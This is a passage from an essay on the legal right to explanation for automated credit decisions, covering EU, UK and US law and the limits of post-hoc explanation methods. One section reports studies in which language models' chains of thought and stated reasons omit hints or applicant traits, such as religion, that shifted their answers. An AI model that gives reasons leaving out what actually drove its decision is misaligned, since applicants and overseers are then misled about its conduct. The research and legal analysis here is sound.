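Austrian law went further than SCHUFA's argument about secrecy by generally excluding access when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data can no longer decide alone what to withhold. It must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much of it the affected person may see.

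This arrangement fits Bovens's definition of accountability rather well, with the authority or court as the forum. The affected person can start the process without being able to judge the mathematics, because the forum does the technical work. An official who receives a formula and a table of scores must be able to tell whether they produced the refusal.

### What courts and authorities have ordered since

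Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw attention to it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a case parallel to CK's, in which the country's Federal Administrative Court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025. The agency in that case had answered a man's request with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had sent companies scores for him in 2016 and 2018, which rated his credit as very good.

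The agency also claimed trade secrecy, but it never identified the secrets or submitted them for review, although the court asked repeatedly. The court ordered the agency to explain within four weeks the purposes for which it used the complainant's data and the logic of the scoring. The order came almost six and a half years after he complained in December 2018, and a refused borrower will usually have found another lender or given up long before then.

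Other authorities have gone beyond ordering better explanations. In September 2025, the Austrian authority gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a complete and intelligible explanation, and barred it from scoring the complainant for automated decisions without his consent (noyb, 2025). It refused to stop the energy supplier in the same case from deciding on contracts automatically. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 that month for sending boilerplate answers to rejected credit card applicants. Article 22 was also a basis for a far larger fine on Uber.

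In Germany, the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA must explain the specific factors and weights behind one consumer's credit score of 85.96%. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the decision is 137 pages long. A bank would have to explain the same kind of information in a letter that a customer can understand.

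### Proving that the score mattered

Several courts have since made the right harder to use. A mail-order company looked up a man's credit rating in April 2019, and its systems could automatically refuse customers who wanted to pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court held that the credit agency owed him an explanation because its rating was a decisive factor for companies like this one. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in June 2026 because nobody had established that the company made any particular decision about him, and the possibility that it had was not enough (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

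The German appeal court OLG Bamberg reasoned similarly in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), a notice that it intended to dismiss a claim against a credit agency. The claimant vaguely suspected that they had lost a tenancy because of a poor score. The court replied that a landlord may have many other reasons, such as another applicant offering more rent. It also saw no reason to make the agency prove anything about other people's decisions.

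This is a reasonable reading of the SCHUFA judgment, which depended on how strongly the lender relied on the score. But to obtain the explanation, claimants have to show that the score decided the matter, and often only the people who turned them down know whether it did. This difficulty of proof partly reopens the gap between the agency and the lender that the CJEU had closed.

In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the LG Bayreuth, a lower German court, presumed that a business which pays for a score relies on it heavily, unless the business shows otherwise. It seems better to put the burden of proof on the business than on the customer, because a bank can check how often it lends to people with low scores and a refused customer can't.

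The caterer has an easier case, since she knows who refused her and when, and the score came from the bank's own model. But a second Austrian ruling could affect her. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof decided in June 2026 that the general economic statistics behind a score are not personal data, even if an agency used them to rate a particular person. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* stresses that the court did not decide whether an agency must disclose those statistics as part of the logic of an automated decision.

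Suppose the caterer's score is low because the model uses a poor repayment rate for self-employed people in her town. Under this ruling, if she asked for her file, she would get her debts and her score but not that rate. To learn about the rate, she would have to rely on Article 15(1)(h) and therefore show that the decision was automated.

### Duties that apply when a human decides

Two newer EU laws depend less on the word "solely". The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) sets out, Article 18(8) covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for human intervention, which includes:

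- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- a chance to express her own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

The bank would therefore still have to explain the decision even if a conscientious clerk were involved. The directive combines the explanation with a hearing and a review, which is roughly what defenders of accountability want. However, it protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession. The caterer is covered if she borrows for a new kitchen at home, but for a new business oven she has to rely on the GDPR, which protects her in either case.

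Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more than credit decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used for recruitment, assessing creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 does not give her a right to a hearing or a review.

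It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay arguably does not affect Article 86, which is in a later chapter on remedies. But Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, an applicant can count on Article 86 only from December 2027.

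### Britain, California and American credit notices

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Rijo explains that organisations may now make significant automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, except where special categories of data, such as health data, are involved. People therefore lose the presumption against such decisions but keep most of the procedure that follows one. The safeguards in Article 22C require an organisation to give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

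California's privacy regulator has written rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules received final approval in September 2025, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. Businesses will have to tell people before they use such technology for significant decisions, and explain its logic and the outcome to those who ask. They must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can change the decision, unlike the airline agent in Vallor and Vierkant's example. The rules may matter less to borrowers than to job applicants, because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial privacy law.

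For loans, American law relies mainly on a much older duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her its specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. This duty applies whether a clerk or a model refused her, and it covers business loans as well as personal ones. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. So it would be unlawful in the United States to give the caterer in the invented case only a score.

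The Act does not oblige the lender to hear her reply. If the refusal rests on a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. She can get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency then has to investigate. She can use this process to remove the paid debt from her record, but not to argue that an accurate record led to a bad estimate.

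### Disclosure, dialogue and access to the model

| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must tell the person | Review or hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a right to contest |
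| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8), since 20 November 2026 | A consumer credit assessment that involves automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86, start date unclear | A decision based on certain high-risk systems that she considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article |
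| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D, since 5 February 2026 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| California's rules, from 1 January 2027 | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Advance notice and, on request, the logic and the outcome | An opt-out, or in some cases a human appeal instead |
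| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit by a person or a machine | The specific principal reasons | None, though another law lets her dispute errors in a credit report |

The Consumer Credit Directive, the GDPR and the British rules let the affected person respond and require a human to become involved. The directive has the broadest trigger of the three but covers only consumer credit. Article 86 of the EU AI Act and the American credit notice require only disclosure, and California lets some businesses choose between offering an opt-out and an appeal.

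Even the rules that require dialogue place fairly few specific duties on the reviewer. The caterer can give her point of view, but none of these provisions explicitly requires the bank to answer her arguments one by one. The bank that refused her may also carry out the review, so she still needs an authority or a court if the second clerk agrees with the first. Each right covers only the decision about her, not the model's treatment of everybody else.

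None of these laws requires anyone to understand the inner workings of a neural network, but they differ in how much access to the model an organisation needs to comply. Article 86 probably demands the least, since a bank could describe the system's role by telling an applicant that it refuses everyone who scores 0.80 or below. American lenders must give a true list of principal reasons, so they have to work out which factors lowered the applicant's score. They can read these off a points sheet, but a complex model needs a method such as SHAP, which may not explain the model's output faithfully.

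The CJEU suggested describing how a change in the data would alter the result, which only requires rerunning the model. A bank can do this with its own model, but a lender that buys its scores may not be able to. This is one reason the SCHUFA judgment placed the duty on the scoring agency.

Checking an explanation takes more access than giving one. If the caterer doubts that her income was the deciding factor, an authority would need the version of the model that scored her, the data as they stood that day, and staff who can rerun the calculation. A bank that has since retrained its model without keeping a copy could still send her a clear and confident letter, but nobody could verify it.

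## Whether an organisation can give true reasons for a model's output

The bank can obey these laws honestly only if it has a true answer to give the caterer, and whether it does depends on what she asks. She may ask what caused her score of 0.71, why the bank relies on this model, or why refusing her was right under the bank's rules.

| Her question | A possible answer | What the bank needs in order to know that it is true |
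|---|---|---|
| What caused the score? | Your unpaid debts lowered it more than anything else. | How the model responds to her data |
| Why does the bank rely on the model? | Its estimates came true more often last year than our clerks' did. | Test results and repayment records |
| Why was the refusal right under the rules? | We lend only above 0.80, and your file is correct. | The rules, her file and sometimes the cause of the score |

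The bank can defend its reliance on the model without looking inside it, as supporters of tested reliability point out. But some rules take more than clerical checks to apply, because they are about causes. If the bank may not mark applicants down for being women, it has to know whether an applicant's sex, or some detail that reveals it, affected the score. A bank that can't establish causes therefore can't fully justify its refusals.

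The bank can sometimes find a cause without looking inside the model, by rerunning it with one entry changed. It has to look inside only if it wants to know how the model got from the entry to the score, or if it doesn't know which entries to change.

Lawyers have disagreed about which of these answers the GDPR requires. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) reported a broad consensus that organisations must be able to justify automated decisions. They quoted the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who thinks the law requires a justification rather than an account of the system's heuristics. The CJEU has since asked for an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to a person's data, which is mainly a question about what caused the decision.

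### Several explanations for one score

Many organisations look for the causes of a model's output with post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Research between 2019 and 2022 showed that a dishonest organisation can manipulate these methods, and that they can give conflicting answers even when the organisation is honest.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely on race or gender, and then disguised them. One model judged German loan applicants by gender alone. After the disguise, LIME's explanations ranked a harmless financial feature as most important for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP's did so for 85%. For a disguised model that predicted reoffending from race alone, the corresponding figures were 100% and 84%. The credit model disguised to fool SHAP agreed with the original on only 80% of test cases. An investigator who compared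 the credit model's results for men and women, instead of relying on the explanations, would easily have detected the discrimination.

Explanations can also conflict when nobody is cheating. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 21 had seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. The simplest of the measures that Krishna and colleagues propose is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

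agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If two methods each list five main reasons for the caterer's score and three match, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Krishna and colleagues tried six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which explanation they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

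Bordt and colleagues argue that better software won't remove the conflict, because there is no single correct way to divide credit for a complicated model's output among its inputs. Each method measures something slightly different, and the result also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the bank's model gives self-employed applicants lower scores. If the bank uses SHAP to compare the caterer with all applicants, who average 0.80, the gap to explain is 0.09, and self-employment accounts for part of it. If the bank compares her only with other self-employed applicants, who average 0.74, the gap shrinks to 0.03 and self-employment no longer appears in the explanation, because everyone in the group shares it. Both calculations are correct, but a bank worried about a complaint will prefer the second.

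This matters less among colleagues fixing a model together, since they all want the most useful answer. A refused loan is what Bordt et al. call an adversarial context. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and it gains nothing by choosing an explanation that helps the caterer challenge the refusal.

The bank can still give her an accurate counterfactual, but it chooses which of many to give. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would usually do better to test the decisions than the explanations. They would forbid opaque models where society will not trust an organisation with this much discretion, and require constrained models instead, such as the readable ones Rudin recommends.

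### What language models leave out of their reasons

A bank that uses a large language model to read applications can ask the model for reasons in plain English. Many current models also produce a *chain of thought*, which is working text written before the answer. Researchers test whether this text reveals what influenced the answer by adding something to the input that they know will influence it.

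In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models' chains of thought disclose what influenced their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model used them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation can still omit what influenced the answer.

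Young extended the experiment to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint. One hint attributed a particular wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across all models, the rate was 35.5% for the hint about the model's earlier answer, 53.9% for the hint about the professor, and 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

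These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of scoring the same cases raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study but 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young used more explicit hints. The results support the claim that models often omit a decisive factor, but they don't establish a particular rate.

A rougher keyword count is more worrying for applicants. Words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt told the models to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so brevity may explain some of the gap. Still, if a bank forwards only the final answer and discards the chain of thought, it loses the more informative text.

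In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to lending than quiz questions with planted hints. They had seven language models act as loan officers on up to 2,500 synthetic applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the writing, and compared the approval decisions. They counted a factor as unmentioned if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

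Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its stated reasons mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications, a single sentence about religion made the difference between rejection and approval. The model's explanation for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, while its explanation for the approval treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points. If the caterer writes as informally as she talks, a model like this could reject her partly because of her style while giving her debts as the reason.

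These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of those detected across all the tasks. The paired versions may also have differed in unintended ways. But a gap of 3.7 percentage points amounts to 3,700 loans per 100,000 applicants, and few of those applicants would learn the reason from the model's own explanation.

Arcuschin and colleagues found these influences without looking inside any model. A bank could do the same with a model it can only query, so it can do more than repeat the model's stated reasons. However, the method finds only factors that somebody thinks to test. Testing each entry in a file of 30 is manageable, but a free-text letter can vary in too many ways to test them all.

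Researchers disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, although the supporting tests used small models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. This is somewhat reassuring for engineers who monitor a model on a hard problem, but less so for the caterer, because a model can probably decide on a short loan file without writing anything down. Even a partly faithful text misleads her if it omits the factor that decided her case.

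Access to a model's internals can reveal some of what the text omits. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used *probes*, small programs that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any of its reasoning, the probes did as well as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought, and afterwards they did better. This is good evidence for the technical camp's claim that finding true reasons may require looking inside the model. However, the researchers knew which hint they were looking for, and an investigator at the bank often wouldn't know what to look for.

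### People invent reasons too

A loan officer who explained a refusal to the caterer might not give the true reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, though none gave its position as a reason. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began publishing their choice-blindness experiments in 2005. In these, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of these swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down.

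Vallor and Vierkant used human self-ignorance to defend holding people responsible for AI. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) uses it to argue against expecting more transparency from algorithms than from people. It quotes a researcher who thinks a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. A credit checker would not give that reason in a letter, and many would sincerely deny it.

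Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and object only to the kind of explanation that some regulators seem to want. When a person makes a decision, others accept a few sentences about the considerations that mattered, without asking which neurons were involved. They think a machine's decision needs the same sort of explanation. They base this view on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means predicting and explaining a system's behaviour as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

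Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 whose crash killed 189 people. Described from the intentional stance, the plane's stability system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to push the nose down. This description omits what investigators most needed to know, that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed. People can redesign software much more easily than they can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for how an algorithm decides, and should by default hold it to a higher standard of transparency.

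In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be no less transparent than people, but thinks we can still demand more transparency from AI because its hidden processes are less predictable. The processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much alike from person to person, while those in AI systems change quickly and vary with developers' data and goals. AI can therefore produce kinds of discrimination that nobody has learned to look for. Hill sees no double standard here, since an equally unpredictable new kind of human being would face the same demand.

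The number of decisions affects which argument is stronger. Suppose 100 clerks each handle 100 applications a year, and one of them dislikes caterers. He can wrong only the caterers among his own 100 applicants, while a model with the same fault can wrong the caterers among all 10,000. Clerks share many prejudices, so they vary less than this example suggests, but an applicant still has some chance of getting a clerk who judges differently. Likewise, a clerk who invents a reason misleads one person, while a faulty explanation program can send the same bad advice to everyone with a similar file.

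A higher standard is also easier to meet with a model, because the bank can run 10,000 invented applications through it, changing one detail at a time, which it could never do with a clerk. Zerilli and colleagues are right about the letter, because the caterer has little use for more than a few accurate sentences. But Günther and Kasirzadeh make the better case about what the bank should find out before it writes to her. At this scale, the bank is careless if it investigates its model no more closely than it would investigate one clerk's hunches.

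### What the law wants reasons for

Human reasons can be useful even when they are poor records of what happened in someone's head. In *Lost in Translation* (2023), Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren ask what the law hopes to achieve by requiring reasons, and find several purposes:

- to make the decision better, because a person who has to explain it takes more care
- to respect the autonomy of the person it affects
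- to give that person due process, including a basis for a challenge
- to strengthen the authority of the institution, by making it accountable and legitimate and by guiding others

They support the emphasis on care with the example of juries, which often give no reasons. The law tolerates this partly because it disciplines jurors in other ways, for instance by making them deliberate until they agree.

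Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that current explanation methods fail at the first three purposes. A lending model does not become more careful because another program will explain its output, and it can't acknowledge the caterer as a person. She gets a clue, such as a chart of feature weights, which an expert would have to interpret and follow up to find the real cause. The methods do well only at strengthening authority. Because they can make people trust a system whether or not it deserves trust, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues consider them risky as well as inadequate.

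This objection is strong against a bank that has software write to the caterer and does nothing more. It is weaker if the software helps an employee who must answer her and can change the decision, because the employee can feel pressure to take care. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence developers, auditors and others around a system, but want evidence that they do. The employee also needs something better than a clue, which is hard to get if another company built the model.

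### When a supplier holds the evidence

The law usually puts the duty to explain on an organisation that deals with the affected person or scores her. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, point out that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender may buy its software from one company, which rents a language model from another and runs it on a third company's servers. Each of them may hold part of the record, and some parts may not exist.

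A typical business system logs the inputs and outputs of the AI service. It often doesn't log the model version, the instructions the software added, the documents it retrieved, the thresholds, or any later processing of the output. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system that a bank tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

Suppose the bank refuses the caterer in May and she complains in September. The bank can still look up its rules and her file. It can also defend its reliance on the model if it has kept its own repayment records and does not depend on the supplier's sales figures. But if the supplier replaced the model in July, rerunning her application will show the new model's result. The bank might then tell her in good faith that $5,000 more income would have changed the decision, even though that was not true of the model used in May.

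A bank that rents a closed model cannot run probes on it either. For now, the best evidence about what influenced a language model's answer may belong to a company that the caterer has never heard of and that may have no obligation to her.

The bank can prevent some of this by contractually requiring the supplier to record every version and setting, keep old versions available for as long as applicants can complain, and rerun a disputed case on request. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get these terms. It could then choose a simpler model that it can store and rerun itself, even if it is somewhat less accurate, or admit to applicants that it does not know what caused their scores.

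## Whether explanations help people overturn wrong decisions

A bank may give an applicant a true reason for refusing him that doesn't help him overturn the decision. Wachter and colleagues were more hopeful, and proposed counterfactual explanations partly to give people grounds for challenging decisions. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused him because of his low income, he can reply that its record of his income is out of date. As they read the GDPR in 2017, he could have his data corrected, but the bank did not have to tell him which entries had mattered, so he might have to check tens of thousands of them.

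Freiesleben and colleagues object that this proposal never specifies when a challenge based on a counterfactual should succeed. In an example with invented numbers, a translator asks a bank for a loan. The bank lends to applicants who score above 0.60, and its model gives him 0.58. The bank tells him, truthfully, that €200 more in monthly income would have got him the loan.

This gives him recourse, since he can take on more work and apply again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve him if he reaches the target in time. But it gives him no ground for a challenge. Even a perfect model would probably give him a higher score if he earned more, so the bank could truthfully tell him the same thing if the refusal were right.

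### Three decisions and four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish normative from epistemic errors by comparing three decisions about the same person. Let y be 1 if he would repay and 0 if he would not, and let p(x) be the true probability that someone with his features x repays. As before, τ is the bank's threshold, p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

- The *normatively correct* decision is d* = y. The bank lends to him if he would in fact repay.
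- The *epistemically correct* decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank lends if his true features make repayment likely enough.
- The *actual* decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

A decision is "normatively correct" if it fits the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay, even if it is not morally right. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision-maker's own standards because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank negotiating with an applicant will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own rules.

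Under these definitions, there are two strong grounds for a challenge: the actual decision differs from d*, or it differs from d. Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker findings about "nearby" people, whose data lie within a small distance of the applicant's.

| Level | What the translator would have to show | Should the bank reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | He would repay | Yes, given its basic aim |
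| Epistemically contestable | His true features put him above 0.60 | Yes, given its own threshold |
| Somewhere contestable | The model decides wrongly about somebody nearby | Not on this ground, because that person may not be him |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimate is off for somebody nearby | Not on this ground, because even a wrong estimate can lead to the right decision |

If the data on file are correct, an epistemic error implies both of the weaker findings, but either finding can occur without one. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so the last two rows provide little information about the translator.

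### Why sound intuitions do not close the gap

Defenders of explanations can reply that people compare an explanation with what they already know. Freiesleben and colleagues trace this idea to Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, and test it on a German dataset of 1,000 credit records. They found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve anyone's chances, so something is wrong with the model. It was a decision tree they had allowed to grow without limit, and it was right in 68% of test cases, compared with about 70% for approving everybody.

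To find out what such a conflict proves, they construct a toy case. Each person has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment is simply x. The threshold is 0.50, so the bank should lend to people above 0.50. The faulty model's estimate rises too fast and then falls:

p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

This model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. "Nearby" means within 0.10.

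Counterfactuals can conflict with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. The toy model refuses someone at 0.20 and approves someone at 0.26. Neither should get a loan, so the intuition is sound and the model's mistake is the approval. The refused person has discovered an error, but if it were corrected, the other person would lose the loan and he would still be refused. If two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, one decision must be wrong, but the counterfactual does not show which.

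LIME, which approximates a model with a straight line near one case, can give an explanation that conflicts with the intuition that an improvement should not lower someone's chances. The toy model's estimate falls as x rises at 0.60, and LIME reports this accurately. The model gives the applicant at 0.60 a score of 0.80 when the truth is 0.60, and gives a slightly worse applicant, at 0.55, a score of 0.90. Although this relationship is backwards, the model correctly approves everyone within 0.10 of the applicant at 0.60. The proof that such a conflict reveals a wrong estimate also requires LIME's line to fit the model well, with an average squared error smaller than the variance that the feature in question contributes to the line.

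*Anchors*, a third method, looks for conditions under which a model's decision almost never changes. In the German data, a simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who wanted a loan for more than 31 months and fell into certain current-account categories. Suppose a lender is confident that applicants with a certain level of savings should get loans this long. Ten of the 83 had that level of savings, so the model refused people whom the lender's rule would approve.

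The argument is less convincing for Anchors than for the other two methods. In Freiesleben and colleagues' toy case, the sound rule tells the bank to refuse people below 0.50, but the applicant is at 0.55, so the rule does not cover him. If a sound rule did cover the translator and gave sufficient grounds for a loan, the refusal would be wrong, but he could see this without an anchor because he would already know the rule and the bank's decision. The hard part would be convincing the bank that the rule is sound. For example, a very high salary may look like a sufficient reason to lend until the bank learns about the applicant's debts.

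Intuitions can also be wrong. A bank may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only one of them can legally sign the contract. Exceptionally high incomes may come with irregular self-employment and therefore more risk. In such cases, a conflict between explanation and intuition is not evidence of error.

### A wrong entry in the file

Suppose the translator's file lists a debt he does not owe. He proves this, and the bank reruns the model with the correct entry and gets 0.66. He now has a strong case because, by the bank's own standard, it should have lent to him.

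The formal result behind this assumes that the model decides correctly when it has correct data. This is a strong assumption, but the bank can hardly deny it without also questioning its other decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data that the organisation used and to have *what-if access*, the ability to try a limited number of other inputs. The translator could find the error by reading his file, but he would have to rerun the model with the correct data to learn whether the error changed the decision. If his corrected score were 0.59, this error would not justify reversing the refusal.

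The counterfactual about income would not have helped him find the debt. The mistake is outside the model's logic, as in Huang and Grote's mortgage case, and their advice to have the applicant check the record applies here too.

Wachter and colleagues' worry about huge files is still partly justified, because the translator can check 30 entries in an evening but not 30,000. With a file that large, the bank could list the entries that would change the decision if they were wrong and ask him to check those first. A single counterfactual that names the smallest change would be a poor substitute for this list.

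### Equally good models that disagree

Now suppose the file is correct, but the bank's data team has trained two other models that are just as accurate overall. They score the translator at 0.63 and 0.64. Either score would get him approved, so he was refused only because the bank happened to choose the third model.

When building a model, developers make some choices for good reasons, some by convention and some arbitrarily, such as the random number that starts the training. Different choices can easily produce models that fit the evidence equally well but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call a group of such models a *Rashomon set* and the differences in their predictions *predictive multiplicity*.

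Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the disagreement puts a lower limit on the chance of error. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process, and 65 approve the translator while 35 refuse him. If he belongs above the threshold, the 35 are wrong about him, and if he belongs below it, the 65 are wrong. So a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about him:

chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

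They propose that banks report this figure to applicants. The bank should draw the models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, so that it cannot pick models that match its decision. Three models are far too few for a good estimate.

The figure is a good reason to review the case, but does not by itself show that the bank should reverse the refusal. The limit would also be 35% if 35 models approved the translator and 65 refused him, although the evidence would then support the refusal. If the bank lent to everybody whom at least one model approved, it would in effect lower its threshold. Agreement between the models does not prove much either, because all 100 could be wrong about the translator in the same way if they learned from data with few self-employed people.

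Still, the bank cannot say that the translator's data required a refusal when equally good models, trained on the same records, would have approved him. Unless it has a reason to prefer the model it used, it has to defend the refusal in some other way or reconsider his application.

### Facts the model never considered

In the last version of the example, the file is correct and 0.58 is a fair estimate for people with the translator's features. But his sister, who has ample savings, signs a guarantee to repay the loan if he does not. The model has no field for guarantees. The score was meant to predict whether the bank would be repaid, and the bank can now expect repayment whatever happens to his income.

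Freiesleben and colleagues use the term *overruling evidence* for facts outside the model's inputs that would change the bank's decision if it considered them. They compare it to the handwritten notes, earlier drafts and version history that a student might produce when a professor accuses them of cheating. It is usually the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision is normatively wrong, since nobody can observe in advance whether a borrower will repay. Sometimes no such evidence exists. An applicant who looks certain to default might win the lottery next year and repay, but he cannot show the bank this today.

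The bank has no model for applicants with this kind of guarantee, so it is now the translator who has to explain why the guarantee should change the decision. Somebody at the bank has to judge his argument. Freiesleben and colleagues think decision-makers should be especially willing to listen when their model predicts poorly or its prediction about the person is uncertain.

They support this with the principle that people should base beliefs on all the evidence they have, and with a theorem that an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with less. As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every threshold. Suppose 200 applicants look the same on file and 62% of them would repay. With a threshold of 0.60, the bank lends to them all and makes 76 mistakes. New information then divides them into 100 people with a 70% repayment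 rate and 100 with a 54% rate. The bank now lends only to the first group and makes 84 mistakes, because 30 people in that group do not repay and 54 of those it refuses would have repaid.

The principle still holds if each mistake is weighted by how much the bank minds it. A threshold of 0.60 implies that the bank minds a default 1.5 times as much as refusing somebody who would have repaid. The weighted total falls from 114 (76 defaults × 1.5) to 99 (30 defaults × 1.5, plus 54 wrong refusals). The bank is better off by its own standards, but 54 people who would have repaid no longer get loans. So letting applicants submit evidence in their favour is different from letting the bank collect more information about everybody.

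### When one counterfactual is enough

All these grounds concern whether the bank judged the translator accurately. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside objections to discrimination, where counterfactuals have a stronger role. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Their definition requires only enough information to start a review, not enough to reverse the decision.

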